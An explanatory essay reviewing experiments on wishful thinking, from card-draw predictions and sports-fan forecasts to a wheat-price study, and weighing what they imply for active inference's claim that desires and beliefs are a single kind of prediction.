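# Does wanting an outcome make people expect it? Wishful thinking as evidence on whether desires are predictions

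## The claim that desires are predictions, and what would test it

Wishful thinking is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. Suppose a farmer hopes for rain on Saturday and a bride hopes for sun, and both read the same forecast, which gives a 50% chance of rain. If the farmer then puts the chance at 60% and the bride puts it at 40%, and nothing else differs between them, their hopes have changed their estimates. This is a mistake, because wanting rain is not evidence that it will rain, and hoping doesn't affect the weather. Psychologists have been running experiments since the early 1950s to find out whether people make this mistake. The answer also bears on active inference, a theory of the brain, because some of its leading proponents hold that wanting something is a way of predicting it.

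### What counts as wishful thinking

A belief represents how probable something is and should change with evidence, while a desire represents how much someone wants an outcome and moves that person to bring it about. Philosophers often mark this difference by "direction of fit". *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains that when a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire doesn't match the world, the world should. If Saturday turns out dry, a farmer who believed it would rain should drop the belief, but he has no reason to stop wanting rain.

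Desirability bias, the research term for wishful thinking, is a rise in the expected likelihood of an outcome that comes from wanting it. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) confine the term to outcomes that a person does not expect to influence. This restriction matters because someone who wants to pass an exam will probably study harder, so a high estimate of passing may be correct, whereas wanting rain does not make it more likely.

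Wishful thinking is easy to confuse with motivated reasoning and unrealistic optimism. Motivated reasoning covers any effect of a person's motives on any judgement, as when someone who does badly on a test decides that the test was poor. A forecast differs from most such judgements because the person eventually finds out whether it was right. Krizan and Windschitl point out that this can restrain optimism. People sometimes lower their expectations to brace for disappointment, and some are reluctant to voice optimism for fear of tempting fate, so a strong desire could even make someone give a lower estimate. Unrealistic optimism means expecting a better future than the evidence warrants, whatever the cause.

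Much of the apparent evidence for wishful thinking shows that people are overoptimistic without showing that desire is the cause. People think themselves less likely than others to fall ill, and they expect their romances to last longer than they do. Such errors can have other causes. Someone may estimate their risk of a disease as lower than its base rate (how often the disease occurs in the relevant population) because they don't know what makes a person vulnerable to it. Someone else may think hard about their own case and very little about other people's. A roulette player may expect the ball to land on a favourite number because the number seems "due", a mistake about chance that someone with no money on the table could also make. Krizan and Windschitl conclude that overoptimism by itself is no evidence of a desirability bias.

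Correlations do not settle the matter either. Voters tend to expect their preferred candidate to win, but the same knowledge may produce both the preference and the forecast. For example, a voter who learns that a candidate is thoughtful may both like her more and rate her chances higher. Ruling this out statistically would require controlling for what each voter knew as well as how much, which is very hard to do. Voters may also come to like a candidate because they expect her to win.

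Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning which outcome people want. They show everyone the same forecast, then promise a random half of them a payment if it rains and the other half a payment if it stays dry. If everyone overestimates the chance of dry weather for some unrelated reason, that error is the same in both halves and cancels out in the comparison. Any remaining difference between the two groups' average estimates of the chance of rain comes from the payment, most likely through the desire it created. A payment may also draw attention to one outcome, which later experiments had to check.

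### Hunger as a prediction

According to active inference, a theory associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between an agent's predictions and its observations. The agent can either revise a prediction or act to make it come true.

Hunger shows how this is meant to work. A person's body carries a standing prediction that blood sugar is adequate. When blood sugar falls, the body's signals no longer match the prediction, and an error arises. The person could in principle remove the error by coming to expect low blood sugar, but eats instead. Yon, Heyes and Press, who are critics of the idea, give the same account of a hungry laboratory rat in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), and the explanation includes no separate craving for food. The rat predicts that its hunger will soon be over, so it also predicts that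 it will press the lever that delivers food, and pressing makes both predictions come true.

According to the theory, precision determines whether a mismatch leads to eating or to revising the prediction. Precision is the confidence given to a prediction or a piece of evidence, and it sets how much weight each gets (mathematically, it is the inverse of variance). If the prediction of adequate blood sugar has very high precision, the error signals cannot shift it, and only finding food can remove the mismatch. The prediction is revised when the evidence has the higher precision, which looks like ordinary learning.

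Friston, writing with the psychologist Sander Van de Cruys and the philosopher Andy Clark, says that some bodily predictions have this confidence from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. The ranking can also change. On their account, a hunger striker's social or ideological expectation temporarily has more precision than the expectation of being fed.

Working models of active inference usually represent goals as a prior preference, a probability distribution over observations that gives high probability to what the agent wants. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, equate the incentive value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so the theory needs no separate quantity for value. In the model, wanting a meal more means assigning it a higher prior probability.

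The single-state view turns that device into a thesis about minds. It holds that one kind of state, prediction, serves as both belief and desire. The two-state view holds that beliefs and desires are distinct states, even if one can influence the other. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) states the single-state view most plainly: "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". The paper responds to the "dark room problem", an objection pressed by Sun and Firestone, which says that an agent that cares only about avoiding prediction errors ought to shut itself in a dark room, where nothing surprising ever happens. *Controlled Optimism* replies that agents leave the room because they predict something better, and that such optimistic predictions can persist against the facts. For example, the body may go on expecting adequate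 glucose throughout a famine, and that expectation sends the person out to forage.

Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, argued that a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire, with desires arising as webs of prior "beliefs". Krupnik (2025) defends this position in *Born to act*, calling the distinction between belief and desire unnecessary. He defines desire as a layered inference that runs from the agent's emotional state down to the precision of its plans.

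Van de Cruys and colleagues also credit an "optimistic slant" with leading people out of the world's dark corners. They cite a 2011 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, which found that people changed their stated probabilities more after good news than after equally informative bad news, a pattern called asymmetric updating. Even if this disputed finding is sound, it would not show that desires and beliefs are the same thing, because a desire quite separate from belief could also tilt how people take in news. Van de Cruys and colleagues also limit how much optimism they endorse, saying in the same letter that effective agents need expectations that are optimistic and yet "sufficiently realistic".

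Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston (2020), in *All Thinking is 'Wishful' Thinking*, combine active inference with a psychological theory of why people seek or avoid knowledge, and aim to dissolve the split between cognition and motivation. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, explain that "wishful" here is neutral between good and bad: an agent looks for observations that match its predictions, and it can "wish" for doom and gloom and look for that. The thesis is therefore not quite that everyone overestimates the chance of getting what they want, though the title sounds that way. Fisher and Hohwy add that reality limits this process, because a person who predicts a cup of coffee in a house without coffee will keep registering an error.

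*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* illustrates the role of motivation on this account with two students. One thinks the exam went well and walks over to see the posted grades. The other thinks she failed and goes to get something to eat. Their motives determine which information they see, but both may have judged their chances well. So Kruglanski and colleagues could be right that motives affect which information people seek, even if hopes never changed people's probability estimates.

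### Three hypotheses about Saturday's rain

For an outcome that the person cannot influence, the possible relations between wanting and expecting lead to different predictions:

- **One state.** If the desire for rain is itself a prediction of rain, the expected likelihood of rain should rise with how much the person wants it.
- **Separate and independent.** If belief and desire are distinct and do not touch, the estimate should stay where the evidence puts it, however much is at stake.
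- **Separate but interacting.** If they are distinct and desire can influence belief, the estimate should move partially, and how far it moves should depend on the ambiguity of the evidence, on incentives and on the kind of answer asked for.

If desires and expectations are independent, a farmer whose crop is drying out can want rain more each day and still say the chance of rain is 50%. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis for the general principle: "Any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief.

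The conditions attached to the interacting hypothesis depend on where a wish could affect a prediction. Krizan and Windschitl distinguish searching for information, evaluating evidence and forming a response. If two weather services disagree, a farmer who hopes for rain can choose to trust the wetter forecast, but a single clear forecast leaves him much less room to do this. If he misreads the evidence through carelessness, paying him for accuracy should make him more careful. And if an experimenter makes him answer "rain" or "no rain" when he thinks the chance is even, he has to guess, and he may say "rain" because he wants it, even though his estimate of the chance hasn't changed.

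Some of these conditions separate the hypotheses better than others. A bias that fades as the evidence gets clearer fits both the two-state view and the single-state view, since Van de Cruys and colleagues describe the final belief as a mixture of prior optimism and sensory evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wanting rain starts the farmer at odds of 3 to 1 for rain, and wanting sun starts the bride at 3 to 1 against. Weak evidence that doubles the odds of rain takes him to 6 to 1, or 86%, and her to 2 to 3, or 40%. Evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by twenty takes him to 98% and her to 87%. The gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 11, even though the example assumes only one state in each person.

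Comparing people's guesses with the probabilities they state is more informative. If a desire and a prediction are the same state, both answers draw on it, and both should lean toward the wanted outcome. A lean that appeared in guesses but not in probabilities would be hard to explain on this single-state view, and easy to explain if desires and predictions are separate states that interact. Raising the stakes while holding the evidence fixed is also a good test, because on the single-state view the estimate has to rise as people want the outcome more.

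The interacting hypothesis also has a weakness, because it can be adjusted to fit almost any result. Van de Cruys and colleagues make roughly this complaint about traditional accounts, in which beliefs and desires interact "in some unspecified way". The complaint is fair unless two-state theorists say beforehand where the bias should and should not appear. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that their own theory is highly testable and that it predicts, among other things, how people will update their expectations given new evidence.

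Their account may be able to handle outcomes like the weather. They hold that whether a prediction behaves like a goal or like a belief depends on the agent's confidence that its own actions can bring about the predicted state. In their example, a child who sees herself as a math whiz discovers that she is not that good at math and revises the expectation, so something goal-like becomes something belief-like. Nobody can make it rain, so perhaps the farmer's prediction of rain loses its precision and settles at the forecaster's 50%. The single-state view would then be consistent with the farmer's desire leaving the estimate unchanged. But the farmer still wants rain as much as ever, and if the prediction of rain has become an ordinary belief, the desire must now be something else. A defender might say it is another prediction, such as one of a good harvest. But the farmer may also want a good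 harvest very much and not expect one, so the same problem arises again.

The theory could also be defended by saying that people can't report the predictions in question. Pezzulo and colleagues do call the prior beliefs that encode value "subpersonal". If so, the farmer's stated 50% is not evidence for or against those predictions, and experiments on stated probabilities don't test the theory. Sharot's study couldn't support the theory either, because it also measured what people said.

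Published active inference models do not have to predict wishful estimates. Junker and colleagues distinguish an older version of the theory, in which optimistic predictions drive action directly, from a newer one in which the agent compares the likely results of its plans with its preferred outcomes. In the newer version, an agent that prefers to see red can explore a world containing only blue, learn correctly that it is blue, and go on preferring red. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, likewise find terms in models of decision-making that correspond to the object and the strength of a desire, although models of motor control need not contain any. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) also separates the two, treating a prior about the state of the body as a belief and a preference as a specification of the observations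 that the agent wants. "Belief" in this literature often means no more than a probability distribution, and a model can include one distribution for what the agent expects to see on Saturday and another for what it would like to see. If the farmer and the bride both keep their estimates at 50%, that would refute the literal claim that his hope for rain and his expectation of rain are the same thing, but it would not refute these models.

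## Drawing a marked card: guesses and probability estimates

The standard experiment on wishful thinking uses a deck of cards. A person is told what share of the cards are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them something, then guesses whether the next card will be marked. The experimenter sets the odds and the stakes separately, so a person can hope for a marked card in one round and fear one in another at the same odds.

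Marks ran the first version, with children, in 1951. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) describes her procedure. Each child faced five pairs of packs. Both packs in a pair held the same share of picture cards (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%), but drawing a picture from one pack earned the child a point and drawing one from the other lost the child a point. Marks told the children the share, and before each draw she asked whether they expected a picture, meaning "what you really believe will happen". Whatever the share, many more children expected a picture when it would earn them a point. When 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would earn them a point, and none did if it would lose them one.

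Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them. Morgan (2025), in *Against The Odds*, ran a similar task with four- and five-year-olds and with adults, and found that both groups predict outcomes that are desirable but unlikely.

The early experiments had weaknesses. In 1954 the psychologist Julian Rotter objected that people had no reason to separate their expectations from their wishes, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. When Crandall and colleagues told participants to be accurate, the bias remained only when half the cards in the pack were marked. Budescu and Bruderman later found it at other proportions too, even though they paid small sums for accuracy. Participants also usually drew the cards themselves, so they might have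 felt that they could influence the draw. Budescu and Bruderman had the experimenter draw for some people, which made no difference to the predictions in two experiments.

### How the bias changes with the deck

In the older studies, the experimenter also knew which cards the participant was hoping for and could have let this show when asking the question. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) removed this problem in *The desirability bias in predictions*. Fifteen students each made predictions about thirty decks of ten cards. Every card in a deck carried one of two marks, such as Z or Y, and the researchers treated one mark as critical. A screen that the experimenter couldn't see told the student whether drawing a critical card would win a dollar, lose a dollar or do nothing. The student then learned how many cards carried each mark and clicked on a prediction. A correct prediction paid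 25 cents, whichever card the student was hoping for, and nobody saw the results until the end.

The students predicted the critical card 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it was neutral and 38% when it would lose them a dollar. The effect depended heavily on the deck:

| Critical cards out of 10 | Predicted when it wins $1 | Predicted when neutral | Predicted when it loses $1 | Gap between winning and losing |
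|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 13 points |
| 4 | 47% | 3% | 17% | 30 points |
| 5 | 90% | 60% | 23% | 67 points |
| 6 | 93% | 90% | 70% | 23 points |
| 7 | 100% | 97% | 80% | 20 points |

The gap is widest at five critical cards because both predictions are then equally likely to earn the 25 cents, so people lose nothing on average by predicting the card they want. A wishful prediction costs more as the deck becomes more lopsided. With four critical cards, predicting one earns 10 cents on average and predicting the other mark earns 15. With three, the figures are 7.5 and 17.5 cents.

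Part of the peak comes from counting in percentage points. When seven cards in ten are critical, nearly everyone predicts one anyway, so a wish can't raise the figure much. An odds ratio allows for this. It is the odds of predicting the card when it is desirable (the share who predict it divided by the share who don't), divided by the same odds when it is undesirable. Irwin's 61% and 48% give odds of 1.56 and 0.92, for an odds ratio of 1.7. When Krizan and Windschitl pooled studies with several deck compositions, the odds ratio was 4.3 at 50%, 3.9 at 90%, 3.3 at 70%, and about 2.6 at 10% and 30%. These differences weren't statistically significant, though the available test was conservative. So the peak at 50-50 is common but not universal. In another experiment by Windschitl and colleagues, the gap was slightly larger with six critical cards than with five.

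### Predictions and probabilities in the meta-analysis

Krizan and Windschitl included only studies that measured predictions, likelihood judgements or bets about a future outcome, varied how desirable that outcome was, and gave participants no real control over it. Their search, which included unpublished work, produced 17 reports.

In fourteen of the experiments, participants made a discrete prediction in a game of chance, and thirteen of these experiments found a significant desirability bias. Krizan and Windschitl could pool twelve, with 841 participants, and got an odds ratio of 2.26 (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.71), which is close to a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. They left out Marks's study, the only one with children, because its odds ratio of 15.9 was far above all the others. Rewarding or urging accuracy made little difference to the odds ratio, which was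 2.09 with such incentives and 2.31 without them.

When researchers instead asked how likely the outcome was, the average effect across nine samples with 286 participants was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12. This is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.01, compared with 2.26 for predictions, and the difference was highly significant.

The effects averaged zero, but about half pointed towards pessimism and a few pointed clearly towards optimism. In 1965 Pruitt and Hoge asked people to estimate the probability that a light would flash, and the estimates were higher when a flash would earn them money. This effect was smaller than the one on predictions, and was not significant among people promised cash for accuracy. Biner and colleagues let people draw from ten cards for a chance to win a hamburger, and found that hungry participants were more confident of drawing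 the winning card.

People also tend to bet on the outcome they want when the odds are even, but these bets are hard to interpret. Someone who bets on a marked card from a losing deck wins one sum and loses another whichever card comes up. People may avoid such bets because they dislike betting against themselves, however likely they think a marked card is.

### The biased-guessing account

Windschitl and colleagues argue that predictions and probability estimates differ because people assess the odds realistically and let desire settle only arbitrary guesses. A student predicting a card from an evenly split deck has to make such a guess. Even with four Zs and six Ys, a student may feel that the next card is unpredictable, and can say "Z" while knowing that Y is more likely.

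They contrast this account with two others. If desire biases how people evaluate evidence, a 4-in-10 chance seems higher when people want one of those four cards. If desire lowers the threshold for a prediction, people judge the 40% chance correctly but consider it enough to predict a card they want. A lowered threshold should affect predictions on any question, whereas desire biases guesses only when the question feels arbitrary.

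The experiment in the table above found the bias even when the experimenter didn't know the stakes. The second experiment gave 39 students trivia questions instead of cards, while 15 others did the card task. One question was whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and students were first told, for example, that they would win a dollar if the true answer was the blue whale, regardless of what they answered. Most people know something that favors one answer to such a question, and would feel inconsistent giving the other. Students chose the answer that the dollar depended on 58% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 52% when it would lose them one, a difference that was not significant. In the card task, the figures were 67% and 41%. If desire had distorted the evidence or lowered the threshold, trivia should have shown at least as much bias as cards, because vague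 knowledge about whales is easier to distort than a stated number.

For the third experiment, with thirty students, Windschitl and colleagues wrote twelve questions that almost nobody could answer, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. The bias returned, with 48% choosing the critical answer when it paid and 31% when it cost them. When the researchers later asked for probabilities, most estimates for these questions were exactly 50%, and the estimates showed no bias. This supports the guessing account, but less strongly than it seems to, because the ordinary questions also showed a gap of 9 points, and the difference between the two kinds of question was not significant.

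The fourth experiment compared guesses and probability estimates directly. Forty-six students saw the same decks, with the same dollars at stake, and read the same question about which card the experimenter had just drawn. Some clicked one of two buttons. Others moved a marker along a line from "definitely" one card to "definitely" the other, with equal chances in the middle. Students with buttons chose the critical card 72% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 38% when it would lose them one. Students with the line put the chance of that card at 53% and 48% on average. This 5-point difference just missed significance (p = .08), and with about two dozen people using the line, the experiment can't rule out a small bias in estimates. It does show that any such bias is much smaller than the one in guesses.

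In the fifth experiment, 44 students answered twice about every deck, first giving a "statistical assessment" on one line and then a "hunch or intuition" on another. The instructions did not say that hunches should be hopeful. The assessments were nearly identical whatever the stakes. With five critical cards, they averaged 50% for winning, neutral and losing cards alike. Hunches were about 8 points higher for winning cards than for losing ones. But hunches about losing cards were no more pessimistic than hunches about neutral ones, and the effect was weaker than in yes-or-no predictions. The instructions also invited students to treat the two answers as different, which may have helped keep desire from affecting the assessments.

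### When nobody supplies the number

A sceptic could say that probability estimates in card experiments are unaffected by desire only because people repeat the number they have just heard. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked will say 50%, which is little evidence of how a wish affects judgement when the chances are unclear.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, ran experiments that meet this objection. They showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability that a random draw would produce one of them. Participants had to judge the proportion by eye. Over four experiments, people who stood to gain from a colour gave it no higher a probability than people who stood to lose, and in two of the experiments the difference leaned weakly towards pessimism. However, Bar-Hillel and Budescu offered a prize for accuracy,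 which may have made people more careful.

Outside games of chance, the results were mixed. Imagining that they held stock in one of two competing firms did not change people's estimates of that firm's chances. When the outcome of the story decided whether they got a real ticket for a $75 lottery, people slightly favoured the side that would earn them the ticket. The same kind of ticket had no effect on estimates of the chance that the Dow Jones index would move by 20 points or more in a week. In that experiment the most accurate estimate also earned $20, and participants' comments suggested that this prize might have suppressed a bias.

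In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) at first seemed to find the missing wishful thinking effect. People who would earn money if a team won gave that team a better chance than people who would earn money if its opponent won. But people also rated a team's chances more highly when the researchers drew attention to it without offering any money. A 2007 working-paper version describes the two effects as very similar in size. The researchers concluded that the payment may have raised the estimates by making a team stand out, and that wishful thinking was "still elusive".

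Joachim Vosgerau proposed in 2010 that people mistake the arousal of having a stake in an outcome, whether excitement or worry, for a sign that the outcome is likely. If so, both feared and hoped-for outcomes should seem more likely than neutral ones, and an experiment that compares only gains with losses could find no difference even though both had raised the estimates. The experiments by Windschitl and colleagues included neutral cards, and they give the proposal little support. Students gave losing cards slightly lower estimates than neutral ones on the probability line, and predicted them clearly less often when using buttons. However, a dollar may have been too little to arouse anyone.

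Other researchers did find that wanting an outcome raised estimates of its probability. Krizan and Windschitl describe two experiments in which Price divided people arbitrarily into teams for a dart contest. Members of each team rated their own contestant's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than members of the other team did. Being on a team also draws attention to its players, so Bar-Hillel's objection may apply here. Klein promised people $15 if a particular competitor won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize raised their estimates of that competitor's chances only when they had learned who won the opening round, so desire may affect estimates only when people have some evidence to interpret.

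Krizan and Windschitl found a more complicated pattern in their own trivia contest, where participants earned more if their teammate won. People were too optimistic about the teammate on easy subjects such as fast-food chains and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music. They seem to have considered how easy the subject would be for their teammate but forgotten that it would be just as easy for the opponent. When the reviewers pooled five of the seven experiments outside games of chance, they found a small average effect on estimates, 0.20 standard deviations. They couldn't include the other two, which found no effect, so the true average is probably smaller.

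### Car races, robots and the intake of evidence

Later work by Windschitl's group found problems with the guessing account. On that account, randomness makes a prediction feel arbitrary, so wishful predictions should be more common for random events. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested this with toy car races in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They randomly assigned 53 students to a blue or a yellow team, and students could win a snack if their team's cars won often enough. Students handled each pair of cars and then predicted the winner. Some races used two smooth, narrow tracks. Others used a wide board with posts, rough strips and lumps of caulk, where the slower-looking car won 18% of the time, compared with 4% on the smooth tracks.

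When two cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and students on the blue team 43%. When the blue car looked faster, the figures were 10% and 2%, and when the yellow car looked faster, the difference was not significant. The bias was largest when the evidence was even, which fits the guessing account. But it was about as strong on the smooth tracks as on the bumpy board, even though the students rated the bumpy races as much more a matter of chance. In a second study, with 72 students, the course had more obstacles, and in a third, with 128 students, a sign over the course read either "Opportunity Parkway" or "Hazard Parkway". Neither the added obstacles nor the signs changed the bias significantly.

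The researchers then tried a game that 256 people played online. Two robots each fetched a grid of coloured squares, and participants predicted which robot would win. In one version, the robot whose whole grid held more squares of a key colour won, so chance played no part. In the other, the computer counted only a randomly chosen section. Participants saw the grids for four seconds, and they wanted their own robot to win because a loss meant having to search for a spelling mistake. They predicted their own robot's victory much too often. Across all the studies, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues found no general tendency for randomness to increase the bias, although there was some sign of it in one of the two games. Wishful predictions therefore don't depend on chance as they would under the 2010 account. The guessing account can still explain why the bias is strongest when the evidence is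 balanced, since people with no better reason to pick either outcome have to guess, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

The drift-diffusion model can show whether desire does more than settle guesses. It treats a choice between two answers as a running tally of noisy evidence. Suppose someone has to say whether a square drawn from a grid will be red or blue. Each glance at the grid moves the tally slightly up for red or down for blue. On a mostly red grid, the tally tends to climb, and its average speed is the drift rate. The person answers "red" when the tally reaches an upper threshold and "blue" when it reaches a lower one.

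A wish for red could give the tally a head start, so that the person needs less evidence to answer "red". It could also change the drift rate, so that the same glances count for more when they favour red. The answers alone may not be enough to tell which has happened. Suppose the thresholds are at +1 and −1, the noise has a variance of 1 per second, and the grid is evenly split, so it gives no drift of its own. A tally that starts at 0.3 instead of 0 reaches the red threshold first 65% of the time. A tally that starts at 0 with a drift rate v reaches it first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), which is also 65% when v is 0.31 per second.

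The two biases have different effects when people decide more carefully. With the thresholds moved out to +2 and −2, the same head start produces "red" only 57.5% of the time, while the same drift produces it 78% of the time. This is because a head start matters less as evidence accumulates, while a biased drift keeps adding to the total. Response times also differ, because a head start mostly affects quick answers, while a biased drift affects quick and slow answers equally. Researchers can therefore estimate both biases by fitting the model to people's answers and response times.

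Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, did this with 147 people. Participants predicted the colour of a square drawn at random from a two-colour grid. The researchers varied the proportions of the colours and made some colours more desirable than others. People needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, as a head start would imply. They also more readily took the evidence as supporting that colour. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, an earlier study using the same type of model, also found both a head start and a faster drift towards desired conclusions. If desire only settled arbitrary guesses, it should not have affected how people took in the evidence.

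This result is hard to reconcile with Bar-Hillel and Budescu's grid results, in which people looked at similar pictures and gave unbiased probabilities. A person who takes in too much red should overestimate the chance of red as well as predict it too often. Perhaps the accuracy prize led people to correct themselves, or perhaps people distort evidence only when they are trying to choose an answer. Strueder and colleagues analysed predictions, so their finding doesn't settle whether taking in evidence in a biased way would also change the probabilities people state.

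### What the split means for the three hypotheses

If the single-state view is right, a wish should raise probability estimates as well as guesses, but in the fourth experiment by Windschitl and colleagues the wish had a large effect on guesses and little or none on estimates. The people who guessed had seen the same decks as those who gave estimates, so a defender of the view can't explain the difference by saying that the deck's composition was precise enough evidence to override the optimistic prediction.

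The defender could reply that a forced choice magnifies small differences. If a wish raised the probability of a card from 50% to 51%, a person who always named the likelier card would name that one every time, though the average estimate would hardly change. This might explain the results for evenly split decks, but not for the others. When only four cards in ten were critical and drawing one would win a dollar, 55% of the predictions made with buttons were for the critical card, but only 21% of the answers on the probability line rated it the likelier card.

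Another defence treats the hunches in the fifth experiment as the real predictions and the statistical assessments as mere arithmetic. Hunches rose with desire and also followed the composition of the deck, as they should if they combine optimism with evidence. But a student who puts the chance at 40% and still has a hunch that the card will come up has two different mental states about the same card. The assessment changes with the evidence but not with the wish, so it is a belief that contains no desire.

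The card results fit both versions of the two-state view. Even if desire never affects belief, it can still affect which answer a person gives, because answering is an action. The biased intake of evidence in Strueder's study and the raised estimates in Klein's contest favour the version in which desire also influences belief, and suggest that it does so when the evidence leaves room for interpretation, as that hypothesis requires. However, none of these experiments made people want anything very much. A dollar or a chocolate bar matters much less than a final does to a sports fan.

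## Forecasting games and prices with money at stake

Sports fans care far more about a game's result than about a dollar, and they get a new result every week. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed National Football League fans through the 2008 season, recruiting roughly equal numbers of supporters of all 32 teams. Of the 728 fans who took part, they analysed the 386 who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys, a cutoff they had set in advance. The dropouts had picked their favourite teams to win about as often as everyone else, so losing them probably didn't distort the results.

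Each week, the fans forecast the winner and the winning margin of every game. The researchers paid each fan $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for every point of average error in the forecast margins, so a fan who missed by an average of ten points earned $1. The week's best forecaster also received $50, and a website showed everyone's earnings.

The fans' favourite teams won exactly half their games. Yet in every week of the season, fans picked their favourites to win at least 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for other teams. The gap averaged 19 percentage points over the season. It narrowed slightly early on and then widened again, and the bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

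The fans' picks for their favourite team's games matched the results more closely as the season went on, but their forecasts of the margins became no more accurate. Picks can improve while the bias stays constant, just as a forecaster who always predicts ten degrees too high can get better at telling warm days from cold ones. Recent results don't always weaken the bias in other settings either. Park (2024), in *Investigation of motivated forecasting in binary event sequences*, found that it stayed the same however long a streak had lasted when people knew the base rate was 50% or were predicting human athletic performance.

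### Separating desire from knowledge

Fans may pick their favourites to win because good teams attract more fans, or because people have more confidence in teams they know. Massey and colleagues therefore controlled for the bookmakers' point spread (the margin they expect), the actual result, each team's winning record and its chance of reaching the Super Bowl, as implied by ticket prices. They also controlled for how much each fan knew about each team and how much of its last game the fan had watched. The gap shrank only from 19 points to 16. With the same controls, the more fans liked another team, the more often they picked it.

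The bias was largest in close games. Fans picked their favourite team about 70% of the time when the point spread implied an even chance of winning, and about half the time when it implied a 30% chance. Massey and colleagues say that unlikely wins become "50/50 propositions" to the people who want them, but the fans only picked winners and didn't state probabilities. As with the cards, a forced choice can magnify a very small difference in estimates.

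The forecast margins are more informative than the guesses about who would win, because fans didn't have to choose between two answers. The margins also leaned towards the fan's favourite team, so the bias appeared in both kinds of forecast. Still, a fan might have reported an optimistic margin out of loyalty, and the payments did little to discourage this. With about 14 games a week, moving one margin by seven points could cost a fan only about 12 cents, apart from any effect on the chance of winning the $50.

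### Raising the price of loyalty

In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) asked 770 fans to pick the winner of a single game in the 2010 season. About half the fans judged a game involving their favourite team, and the rest judged a game between two teams they felt fairly neutral about. The researchers randomly promised each fan either a $5 or a $50 gift certificate for a correct pick. A fan who gives his team a 40% chance but picks it anyway forgoes $1 on average with the smaller prize and $10 with the larger one, compared with picking the opponent.

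Supporters picked their own team 81.0% of the time for $5 and 75.7% of the time for $50, a difference that was not significant. Some of these picks were sensible, because slightly more than half the supporters were fans of the better team. Simmons and Massey therefore compared supporters with neutral fans. The odds of picking the better team were 4.5 times as high among its supporters as among neutral fans, and 4.9 times lower among supporters of the weaker team than among neutral fans.

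The researchers also counted 313 fans as "true believers" in their picks because these fans gave the predicted winner more than a 50% chance, expected to be more surprised if it lost, said they were extremely motivated to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed the prediction. The bias was somewhat smaller in this group, but still clear, even with $50 at stake. Fans picking their team out of loyalty, without believing it would win, therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, the fans answered these questions after making a pick they couldn't change, and some may have talked themselves into believing it.

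Even a sincere belief need not come from desire. A fan may know his own team's strengths well but little about its opponents. His friends and local newspapers may favor the team too, so he hears good arguments for one side all season. Massey and colleagues controlled for how much fans knew, but they could not control for which facts the fans had learned or who had told them. Someone who didn't care about the result might make the same forecast after years among the same people.

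Random assignment removes this problem, because the people on each side should then have similar knowledge, friends and loyalties on average.

### Farmers, Bakers and the price of wheat

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) used this method with 145 Oxford students, none of them studying business, finance or economics. Each student saw twelve charts of what were supposedly wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices, and predicted the price on day 100 for each. Prices could range from £4,000 to £16,000. Mayraz made some students "Farmers", who earned more if the final price was high, and others "Bakers", who earned more if it was low. In most sessions, each £1,000 of imaginary profit was worth £1 in real money. Students in both roles also received a bonus for accuracy. One chart, chosen at random, determined their pay.

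Farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average than Bakers did (standard error £123). This difference is less than 4% of the possible range, but it was highly statistically significant (p = .0002). The students gave numbers on a continuous scale, so the result can't come from a forced choice between two answers.

Hedging could have hidden some of the bias. A Farmer already does well if the price is high, so a cautious one may predict a lower price than he expects in order to collect the accuracy bonus when the price is low. A cautious Baker has the opposite incentive. Thirteen students admitted deliberately predicting prices that differed from what they expected, and Mayraz left them out of the main analysis. With them included, the gap was £390.

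The labels on the charts are also unlikely to have caused the gap by drawing attention to particular prices. The Farmers' charts had an arrow at £4,000, marking the cost of growing wheat, and the Bakers' charts had one at £16,000, marking what they would receive for their bread. If the arrows had pulled predictions towards them, Farmers would have predicted lower prices than Bakers. One weakness of the design is that everyone in a session had the same role, so something said in one room could have affected all the students there. Mayraz's standard errors allow for similarity among one student's answers, but not among the answers of different students in the same session.

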